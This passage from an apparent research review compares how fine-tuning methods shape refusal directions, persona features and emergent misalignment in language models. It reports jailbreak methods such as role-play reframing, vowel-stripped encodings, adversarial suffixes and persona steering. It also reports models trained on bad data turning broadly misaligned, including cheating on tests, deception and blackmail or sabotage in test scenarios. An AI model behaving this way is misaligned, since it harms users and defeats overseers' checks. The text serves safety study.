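Nguyen and colleagues link the circuits they found to particular weaknesses. After SFT, Llama was vulnerable to attacks that reframe a request, such as role-play (65% success) and instructions to sound happy to help (56.7%). They attribute this to Llama's reliance on attention heads, which respond to wording. Qwen, which relies on MLPs, resisted reframing better but remained more vulnerable to encoded requests, such as those with the vowels removed.

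Gemma is a counterexample, because its SFT and ORPO versions had similar circuits, in which all the components tested promoted refusal, but reframing attacks succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time after SFT and never after ORPO. Qwen's weakness to encoded attacks also predates its tuning, since more than 70% of them worked on the base model. The links between circuits and attack success are correlations across nine tuned models, with 60 prompts for each kind of attack, and nobody tested whether changing a circuit made the corresponding attack harder.

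### The claimed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues propose an "alignment trilemma" based on these results. They want refusal to be spread over many components, so that no single failure disables it. They also want steering towards refusal to leave other abilities intact, and mistakes to be correctable with small, local edits. They argue that none of their methods achieves all three.

The first and third goals conflict almost by definition, because editing one component can't correct much if no single component matters much. The conflict would arise for any training method, so finding it here reveals little about SFT or ORPO in particular.

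Whether steering damages other abilities depends more on the model family than on the method. The researchers tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%. In Llama, moderate steering cut accuracy to 0–4% under every method. The next table shows the effect of stronger steering in the other two families, mostly at the layers where the refusal direction had the greatest relative length. The researchers measured attack success on 250 WildJailbreak prompts.

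| Model and method | Attack success, before and after | MMLU accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, reasoning SFT | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

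Gemma kept its accuracy under all three methods. Reasoning SFT made Gemma the easiest to steer towards refusal but Qwen the hardest. Steering Qwen's ORPO version at the layers with the largest patching effects worked about as well. It lowered attack success from 18.8% to 8.4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

The case against individual methods also relies on other criteria. ORPO supposedly fails because it refuses too many harmless prompts, but SFT does too, and this is a different problem from losing accuracy under steering. Reasoning SFT supposedly fails partly because its long answers take more compute to produce, which isn't among the three goals. The ORPO version of Gemma comes close to meeting all three goals. Its refusal is spread out, its accuracy survives steering, and steering away from refusal lowered its over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4% while attack success rose only from 3.2%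 to 4.0%. It fails only if a correction has to target a single component.

The evidence on single components is unreliable. Steering one of Llama's attention heads at zero strength should change nothing, but the model started repeating the question, so the setup must have disturbed it in some other way. Zero-strength steering at different layers also gave the ORPO version of Qwen MMLU scores of 49.5% and 57.0%, so differences of several points between methods may be artefacts.

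The trilemma is best read as a summary of the weaknesses of nine tuned models. Nguyen and colleagues limit it to methods that use a fixed dataset. They excluded online reinforcement learning because a model that generates its own training data can't be matched to the others.

### Adversarial training changes which layer controls refusal

In a second controlled study, *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the refusal direction while training Mistral 7B in two ways from the same base, with the same random seed and 500 training steps. One run used plain SFT on general dialogues. The other used Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which trains on the same dialogues plus harmful requests with adversarial suffixes. R2D2 keeps updating the suffixes to work against the current model, and trains the model to avoid the harmful answer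 and give a fixed refusal.

At several checkpoints, Lan and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions at many layers and token positions. They discarded any direction whose removal changed the model's output on safe prompts too much, then selected the remaining direction that best moved activations between the refusing and complying sides. For the R2D2 model, the table shows the selected direction's layer, the success of a fixed set of attacks, and the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts.

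| Step | Attack success, R2D2 | Attack success, SFT | Over-refusal, R2D2 | Over-refusal, SFT | Best layer, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0% | 50.5% | 100.0% | 6.4% | 23 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 58.8% | 66.4% | 7.6% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 57.8% | 22.8% | 7.6% | 0 |

R2D2 first made the model refuse everything. As the model began answering harmless prompts again, attacks started to work, and the best direction moved from a late layer to the first one. With SFT, the best direction had already moved to an early layer by step 50. New attacks generated against the R2D2 model at step 500 succeeded 61.3% of the time, which means much of its apparent robustness applied only to the fixed attacks.

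The move may reflect the selection rule more than a change in refusal. Directions in late layers still separated harmful from safe prompts at step 250, but they no longer qualified because removing them changed the output on safe prompts too much. The early direction that replaced them was much weaker, and the score for pushing safe prompts towards refusal fell from about 0.97 to 0.20.

Removing the early direction also made the model refuse more, whereas removing an ordinary refusal direction makes a model refuse less. At step 500, attack success fell from 25.0% to 0.3% and over-refusal rose from 22.8% to 36.4%. When Lan and colleagues removed three directions from that layer, the model refused 96.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Perhaps the model refuses by default and uses this early information to detect when it can safely answer.

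The number of dimensions barely changed during training. Lan and colleagues stacked the candidate directions into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$ and computed its effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The result is 1 if all the directions are parallel and 2 if they split evenly between two perpendicular axes. It stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 in both runs, so Lan and colleagues conclude that R2D2 reorganised refusal without spreading it over more dimensions.

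However, they didn't rescale the candidates to equal length before stacking them. Two perpendicular directions with lengths 10 and 1 have an effective rank of only 1.06, because the longer one dominates. Late-layer directions are probably much longer than early ones, so a change in the early layers, where the best direction moved, could have little effect on the measure.

Overall rotation doesn't explain robustness either. By step 500, the main directions had rotated by up to 53 degrees from an early checkpoint in the SFT run and up to 43 degrees in the R2D2 run, but the SFT model was easier to attack. R2D2 changes both the data and the loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects. There is also only one run of each kind.

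### Refusing questions that an image can't answer

In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of methods on a different kind of refusal. They gave three models that take both images and text 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying image. They compared each original model with versions tuned by SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, a preference method similar to DPO but without a reference model. The table shows how often each version refused and, in brackets, how often it mixed refusal language with an attempted answer.

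| Method | InternVL3 2B | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (1.6%) | 34.7% (2.4%) |
| SFT | 87.7% (27.9%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (2.1%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (1.7%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

SFT and ORPO gave similar results in every model, which is consistent with imitation making up much of ORPO's loss. DPO and SimPO, which only compare responses, usually raised refusal less, but DPO's effect on Qwen was nearly as large as SFT's. Up to a third of responses were mixed, so the high refusal rates overstate how cleanly the models refused. None of the tuned models refused a simple request to describe an image.

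Suresh and colleagues steered only the original models, so their internal results don't compare the four methods. For each model, they computed a direction from questions it had refused and questions it had answered. This ties the direction more closely to the model's behaviour than a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts does. Adding the direction raised refusals by 1 to 15 percentage points under seven sets of instructions, while random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had no such effect. These models could therefore be steered towards this kind of refusal before tuning, but we don't know whether SFT and DPO changed the direction differently.

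### The same method can have opposite effects

DPO's uneven effect on the image models also appears in safety training. When Zbib and colleagues applied DPO after SFT, some models refused less and another refused more. In Qwen 2.5 7B, over-refusal fell from 18.6% to 13.7% and refusal of harmful prompts fell from 92.4% to 89.5%. In Llama 3 8B, over-refusal rose from 22.0% to 31.3% and refusal of harmful prompts rose from 92.8% to 96.2%. All five of their models had refusal directions that separated harmful from harmless prompts well, so finding such a direction wouldn't have predicted whether DPO would raise or lower the refusal rate.

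Differences late in pretraining can also change what DPO does. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two branches of a model, one that ended pretraining on web text and the other on safety data. Both then went through the same SFT and DPO. On three safety benchmarks, DPO on general human preferences lowered the refusal rate by 9.1 percentage points in the web branch and 6.8 points in the safety branch, averaged over three seeds.

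The order of training matters too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions they couldn't answer. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' general ability, while teaching them second preserved it.

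## Do other alignment traits follow the same pattern as refusal?

As with refusal, researchers can find directions for other trained traits and steer models with them, and pretraining seems to supply at least part of the representation. But tuning affects some traits more than others. Truthfulness directions hardly change, while in Olmo 3 the moral subspace rotates during SFT and the refusal direction is mostly new. Researchers don't yet know whether SFT and reinforcement learning change a trait in the same way internally, because the main study that used both methods examined activations only after SFT.

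### Are harmful and safe statements opposites inside the model?

A model that rejects a harmful claim should also accept its opposite. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) tested whether this holds for the activations of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset paired statements such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". In a second dataset, the two statements in each pair differed only by the word "not".

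Their method builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for what a model treats as true without using any labels. Each statement $x$ gets two versions, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". A linear probe turns the activation for each version into a score $p$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average of

$$\big(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

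The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second term stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5.

Sadiekh and colleagues then compare the scores of the safe statement $s$ and the harmful statement $h$. Agreeing with one should go with rejecting the other, so $p(s^+)$ should be close to $p(h^-)$, and $p(s^-)$ close to $p(h^+)$. Polar Consistency (PC) measures the mismatch:

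$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(p(s^+)-p(h^-)\big)^2 + \big(p(s^-)-p(h^+)\big)^2\Big]\cdot \text{sign}(\Delta_1)\cdot\text{sign}(\Delta_2)$$

$$\Delta_1 = p(s^+)-p(h^+), \qquad \Delta_2 = p(h^-)-p(s^-)$$

PC is negative when the "Yes" versions favour one statement and the "No" versions favour the other. The Contradiction Index (CI) is high when the probe agrees with both statements or rejects both:

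$$\text{CI} = p(s^+)\,p(h^+) + p(s^-)\,p(h^-)$$

In one of the paper's examples, the safe statement scores 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one scores 0.11 and 0.89. Both differences in the PC formula have a magnitude of 0.03 and both signs are positive, so PC is 0.0009. CI is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89, or 0.17. In another example, the scores are 0.74 and 0.26 for the safe statement and 0.84 and 0.46 for the harmful one. "Yes" scores higher than "No" for both statements, which gives a PC of −0.21 and a CI of 0.74.

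Values near zero are better on both measures, but they show only that the scores are consistent. If the safe statement scores 0.14 and 0.86 and the harmful one 0.91 and 0.09, the probe ranks the harmful statement higher. PC is still only 0.003 and CI 0.20, almost as good as in the first example. A probe that scores everything 0.5 has a PC of 0 and a CI of 0.5. In the larger models, the median CI was 0.41 even at layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy.

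Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy, better PC and CI, and less variable results than base models. The probes also responded to the meaning of "not". When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless token "ttt", PC in the larger models changed by 0.27 on average and CI by 0.32. The differences between the two datasets of real statements were only 0.03 and 0.07.

The study can't rank SFT, DPO and RLHF, because it puts all the tuned models in one group. The larger models in that group include Llama 3 8B Instruct, two Gemma chat models and a version of the safety classifier Llama Guard, and the smaller ones include models tuned on hate speech. A model trained to recognise harmful text may separate these statements well without learning anything about how an assistant should behave.

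*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) shows that features other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss equally well. Such a feature could be any yes-or-no property, such as whether a statement mentions women. If a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every statement with this property, and does the reverse for all other statements, both terms of the loss are zero regardless of which statements are true. Better CCS scores after tuning could therefore mean that the models represent harm more coherently, or that some other contrast between the statements became easier to detect.

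### A compliant persona can override refusal

A chat model normally answers as a helpful assistant, but a prompt or a steering vector can give it a different persona. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied how a compliant persona affects refusal. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to be either compliant or the opposite, and took the difference between the mean activations at the end of the prompt under the two instructions. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

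Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of its responses counted as compliance. More than half were degenerate (incoherent or otherwise broken). The table shows the results when Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction or removed the persona direction. Each cell gives the percentages of refusals, compliant answers and degenerate responses, in that order.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
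|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 / 1.0 / 1.6 | 69.0 / 5.1 / 25.9 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 / 42.2 / 56.2 | 31.9 / 30.0 / 38.0 |
| Persona, plus refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6 / 95.8 / 1.6 | 23.0 / 66.1 / 10.9 |
| Persona, plus refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8 / 30.7 / 26.5 | 69.6 / 16.9 / 13.4 |
| Persona, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8 / 1.6 / 1.6 | 67.1 / 6.4 / 26.5 |
| Persona, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9 / 10.2 / 3.8 | 75.7 / 12.8 / 11.5 |
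| Persona, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8 / 18.8 / 31.3 | 38.3 / 27.8 / 33.9 |
| Persona, then random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 / 44.4 / 54.0 | 32.3 / 30.4 / 37.4 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late in the network, where it blocks a refusal that earlier layers have already computed. Their design partly guarantees this result. They add the persona vector at layer 20, so it can't affect earlier layers, and removing it at the same layer undoes the steering. Removing it at layer 22 is a fairer test, and this restored most of Llama's refusals, while removing a random direction restored none. Removal at layer 24 was much less effective, so a good part of the persona's effect on refusal seems to occur between layers 22 and 24. Steering at an earlier layer would show whether a persona can also interfere with how the model computes refusal.

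The failure to restore refusal from layer 14 is also hard to interpret. Almost all of Llama's responses in that condition counted as compliance, but their average score for harmful content was 0.8%, lower than the 1.3% without steering. The model was apparently giving very little harmful help even when it didn't refuse.

The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that these similarities are too weak for one direction to cancel the other. But cancellation also depends on the lengths of the vectors. At a cosine of −0.18, a persona vector five times as long as the refusal signal would cancel 90% of it.

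Ordinary refusals may depend much less on persona. Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating a persona direction in Olmo 3 changed the decision on only one of 100 requests, compared with none for random directions and 12 for a direction related to moral judgement. The two studies used different models and computed their persona directions differently. They also tested different things, since a strong push towards compliance can override refusal even if refusal doesn't normally depend on the persona direction. Neither study compared training stages.

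### Emergent misalignment after SFT and after reinforcement learning

Persona may also explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with both SFT and reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, so their study is the closest available comparison of the two methods for a trait other than refusal.

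Researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance, then asked it unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same subjects didn't have this effect.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that describes GPT-4o's activations with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad data and steered the model with each. The one with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.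 Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and it rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model's answers showed any misalignment.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. Misalignment again spread to unrelated questions. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a full example answer, so the researchers suggest that training draws on a persona the model already represents. In some of its written reasoning, the model mentioned personas such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", which supports this explanation.

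But Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, which had only been through SFT in these experiments, and did not measure it in o3-mini. For reinforcement learning, they relied on the model's answers and written reasoning. They also studied reward hacking, where a model learns to pass tests by cheating. SFT on examples of cheating made GPT-4o's toxic persona feature more active. An o3-mini model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning also became more deceptive, but they did not measure the feature there either. SFT and reinforcement learning therefore have similar effects on behaviour, but we don't know whether they act through the same features.

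Written reasoning may also become a poorer substitute for internal measurements. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The one clear difference in behaviour between the methods appeared when Wang and colleagues repeated both experiments on "helpful-only" models, which had not learned to refuse harmful requests. Reinforcement learning made these models substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones, while SFT made both about equally misaligned. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own samples, as in reinforcement learning. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account of reinforcement learning, since safety training makes bad answers rarer and leaves fewer for the reward to reinforce.

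In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that became less active after SFT on bad advice. The feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of every assistant message. Restoring its activity reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, but suppressing it in the original model caused little misalignment. Becoming misaligned therefore seems to involve both a stronger bad persona and a weaker assistant persona.

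*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) reports that a single "provocative" feature could produce two traits that look quite different from the outside, broad misalignment and excessive agreement with a user's beliefs. The feature raised misalignment by 53% and excessive agreement by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar changes in four open-weight models, so the pattern isn't specific to GPT-4o. Steering these models with single features caused misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which is further evidence that the personas come from pretraining.

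*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives a different account, in which harmful tuning damages a model's ability to represent distinct personas. In Qwen3 235B, activations under different persona prompts spanned fewer dimensions after harmful tuning than after harmless tuning. Both accounts could be correct, since a model that always leans towards one persona would also distinguish less between the others. But they make different predictions about reinforcement learning, and neither prediction has been tested.

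### The same data and loss can move a persona in opposite directions

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the effects of SFT can depend on which weights it updates. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on insecure code in two ways: by updating all the weights, and by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

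After LoRA, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full SFT. The overall change in the model's activations was toward the misaligned persona direction with the smallest LoRA addition (cosine 0.17) and away from it with full SFT (cosine −0.10).

Drake and Eberstadt think that adopting a bad persona is a shortcut that makes insecure code more likely without the model having to learn exactly when to write it. This is useful if training can change the model only a little. Full SFT has enough capacity to learn the narrow behaviour directly. However, the learning rate was twice as high for full SFT, so the two runs differed in more than capacity.

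The result also depended on the data. Full SFT on bad medical advice made about 24% of answers misaligned. Steering the model away from the persona direction during this training roughly doubled the rate to 50%, with an increase in all three random seeds. In a model tuned on openly harmful data, ablating the direction after training reduced misalignment from 21% to 10%, so about half of it remained. Tülu 3's SFT model similarly kept most of its refusals after ablation.

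These results cover one model family, and some come from a single run. They still complicate comparisons between tuning methods, because two models with the same base, dataset and loss can end up with different internal signatures. If researchers tune one model with LoRA and another with full SFT, they could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of DPO or RLHF.

### How far does trained character generalise?

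Developers would like good behaviour to spread as widely as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using fictional scenarios in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Anthropic's earlier safety training was mostly RLHF on ordinary conversations, which was enough for chat but didn't reliably prevent misbehaviour when Claude acted on its own with software tools.

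The researchers first used SFT to train Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing. Training worked much better when they added an explanation of the ethical reasons. A small dataset about other people's dilemmas also worked as well as a far larger one about the AI's own dilemmas.

| SFT data | Size in tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
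| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the similar dilemmas improved scores on those dilemmas but did little to improve the model's behavior elsewhere. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice data. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step of rewriting the advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the misalignment rate was 19%.

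The large effect of adding reasoning to the examples resembles Nguyen and colleagues' result for refusal. Kutasov and colleagues also report that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning when the rewards were suitable, but give no figures for that comparison. They measured only behaviour, so it's unclear from their work whether the two methods changed the same internal features.

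Another approach was to train the base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs before any chat tuning. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which improved the model further. If a model's character comes partly from stories it was trained on before chat tuning, a comparison that starts at the SFT stage will miss part of its source.

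Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an ordinary reinforcement learning run. This model beat a baseline with the same amount of training on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved scores for deception and reward hacking in other areas. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may entrench a beneficial persona, but they did not examine the model's activations or compare it with an SFT model trained on the same traits.

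These successes are not typical of alignment training. Lindsey writes that it often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found examples of this. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to misbehave in a scenario that gave the AI a different name. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

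## Is the signature of a multi-stage pipeline noisier?

No study has directly tested whether pipelines built from SFT and DPO leave a noisier refusal signal than RLHF does. The closest experiment repeated SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with several random seeds, but it trained models to use software tools, not to refuse. SFT changed those models reproducibly, while the changes from DPO and reinforcement learning were hard to tell apart from differences between runs.

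### Four meanings of noise

"Noisier" can mean at least four things, and a model can be noisy in one sense but not in another.

- Sampling noise is variation in the estimated direction from one set of prompts to the next. Researchers measure it by computing the direction from several random samples of prompts and taking the cosine similarities between the results.
- Seed noise is the difference between training runs that share method, data and settings. Measuring it means training the model several times and comparing the runs on the same prompts.
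- Spread is the number of separate directions or features that refusal depends on. A common test is to ablate one direction and count the refusals that remain.
- Overlap is the extent to which harmful and harmless requests produce similar activations. One measure is the gap between the two group means along the refusal direction, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If both groups follow a bell curve, a ratio of 5 gives an AUROC of almost 1, and a ratio of 1 gives 0.76.

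Only sampling noise and seed noise are random variation. Spread and overlap describe a single model and could be identical in every run.

Seed noise matters most when comparing tuning methods. Suppose the refusal directions of an SFT model and a DPO model have a cosine similarity of 0.7. If directions from repeated runs of the same method have a similarity of 0.95, the two methods produce different directions. But if that similarity is also only 0.7, switching methods changes the direction no more than changing the seed does.

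A simple correction makes this precise. Treat each run's direction as its method's average direction plus a random deviation, and assume the deviations are at right angles to everything else, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are. Then the cosine between the average directions $m_A$ and $m_B$ of two methods is

$$\cos(m_A, m_B) \approx \frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here $c_{AB}$ is the typical cosine between a run of method A and a run of method B, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the typical cosines between two runs of the same method. In the example, the corrected cosine is 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, when runs of the same method have a cosine of 0.95, and 1 when they have a cosine of 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues trained each model only once, so the cosine of 0.72 between their SFT and ORPO directions in Gemma could fit either case.

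### The choice of prompts

Sampling noise is usually small. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a reference direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B from almost 20,000 prompts. They then computed 100 more directions, each from a random sample of 32 harmful prompts the model had refused and 32 harmless ones it had answered. The cosine similarity between these directions and the reference averaged 0.96, with a minimum of 0.90. Using up to 128 harmful prompts instead of 32 changed steering results by at most 4 percentage points.

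Changing the source of the prompts mattered more. A direction computed from XSTest had an average cosine of 0.70 with directions from the larger pool. This gap is as large as some of the gaps between tuning methods, so a comparison of pipelines has to use the same prompts for every model.

Sampling noise shows little sign of depending on the tuning method. In Nguyen and colleagues' resampling test, the directions that agreed less came from one model family, Qwen.

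### An experiment with repeated training runs

The most thorough study of seed noise is *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* by Chen, Le and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3 1.7B on function calling, where the model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. SFT used 900 examples for 29 steps. DPO used 398 preference pairs for 12, 29 or 60 steps. GRPO ran for 100 to 300 steps with a reward for correct calls. Every run started from the base model, so the experiment compares separate methods rather than the stages of a pipeline.

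To compare two models, Chen and colleagues built a graph of features that tend to be active together. They ran each model on 500 passages of general text and used sparse autoencoders to describe the activations at layers 14 and 22. The link between feature $i$ at layer 14 and feature $j$ at layer 22 has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{x} z_i(x)\,z'_j(x)$$

where $z_i(x)$ and $z'_j(x)$ are the two features' activities at the end of passage $x$. (The sum leaves out the smallest products.) They kept the 10,000 strongest links, $E$, and defined the distance between two models as

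$$D = 1 - \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If training replaces 300 of the 10,000 links, the two graphs share 9,700 links out of 10,300 in total, so $D$ is 0.058.

The null test compares each trained run's distance from the base model with the distances between repeated runs of the same method. Those between-run distances form a band, and a run counts as outside it if its distance from the base is greater than all of them.

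| Training | Runs | Distance between runs | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA, Qwen3 1.7B | 20 | 0.0298–0.0390 | 0.0571–0.0635 | 20 |
| SFT of all weights, Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 |
| SFT with LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 |
| DPO with LoRA, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 |
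| DPO with LoRA, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 |
| GRPO of all weights | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 |

SFT passed the test in every run on both models, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The original experiment had four seeded SFT runs with LoRA on Qwen, and Chen and colleagues later raised this to 20 because the number of runs limits what the test can prove. Suppose training only added random variation, so the base model was like another run. With $k$ runs, each of the $k+1$ models would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it was the base would be at most $1/(k+1)$. This limit is 1 in 5 for four runs and 1 in 21 for 20 runs, however large the distances are.

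DPO's results are at the edge of its band. As training got longer, the number of runs outside the band went from three to one and back to three, and the distance from the base hardly grew.

After 29 steps, all four SFT runs with LoRA were further from the base than all four DPO runs. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate them this completely, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 35.

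This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the SFT runs used a learning rate of 0.00005 and the DPO runs used 0.000005. Chen and colleagues disclose this tenfold difference and note that a smaller learning rate would by itself reduce DPO's distance. They also argue that too little training can't be the explanation, because DPO's distances are flat. But even the 60-step DPO runs had only about a fifth of the SFT runs' training, measured as steps times learning rate.

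The measure may also have a floor. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the base model's graph on a different type of GPU, it was 0.037 away from the original, presumably because tiny numerical differences reordered the links near the cut-off. The distances in the table all come from one type of GPU, but those for DPO and GRPO are about as small as this. Any slight change to a model might produce such a distance, in which case the measure couldn't distinguish a quiet method from a noisy one. Chen and colleagues withdrew an earlier finding that the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from zero to two to four with more training. That analysis had mixed GPU types.

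### What the null result for reinforcement learning means

Every GRPO run was within its band, but GRPO had changed the model. Accuracy on function calling rose from 53% to about 89%. In a direct comparison, GRPO had also moved the activations about 60% as far as SFT had.

The null test can miss a real change that every run shares. Suppose training moves each run 1 unit in a common direction and 2 units in a direction of its own, at right angles to the rest. Each run is then $\sqrt{1+4}$, or 2.24, units from the base, while any two runs are $\sqrt{4+4}$, or 2.83, units apart. Every run falls inside the band even though they all share the 1-unit change. Averaging the runs would reveal this shared change, because their individual movements would largely cancel out.

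The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, so the band is probably wider than it would be if only the seeds had differed. The test used general text, where a change specific to function calling might not show. When Chen and colleagues used function-calling prompts instead, the runs varied so much that the test could not detect even the effect of SFT.

This measure therefore can't distinguish the effect of a short GRPO run from run-to-run variation. Reinforcement learning may still leave a signature, and the result isn't direct evidence about RLHF, because an automatic check supplied the reward.

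Which method is noisier in the table depends on whether seed noise is measured in absolute terms or relative to the total change from the base. When training updated all the weights, SFT runs were about three times as far apart as GRPO runs, but they had also moved much further from the base. Seed noise was about a third of the total change for SFT and about as large as the total change for GRPO. This ratio matters more for recognising a method by its signature, so SFT is the less noisy method for that purpose.

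A model's graph can change without its mechanism changing. Chen and colleagues disrupted the features that set the SFT graph apart, and this affected the model's output. But in both of the tests they could interpret, these features mattered slightly less in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to features specific to the base graph.

### How much refusal varies between runs

Much less is known about seed noise in refusal. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier work had compared refusal mechanisms within one run or between different models, but never between runs of the same data recipe.

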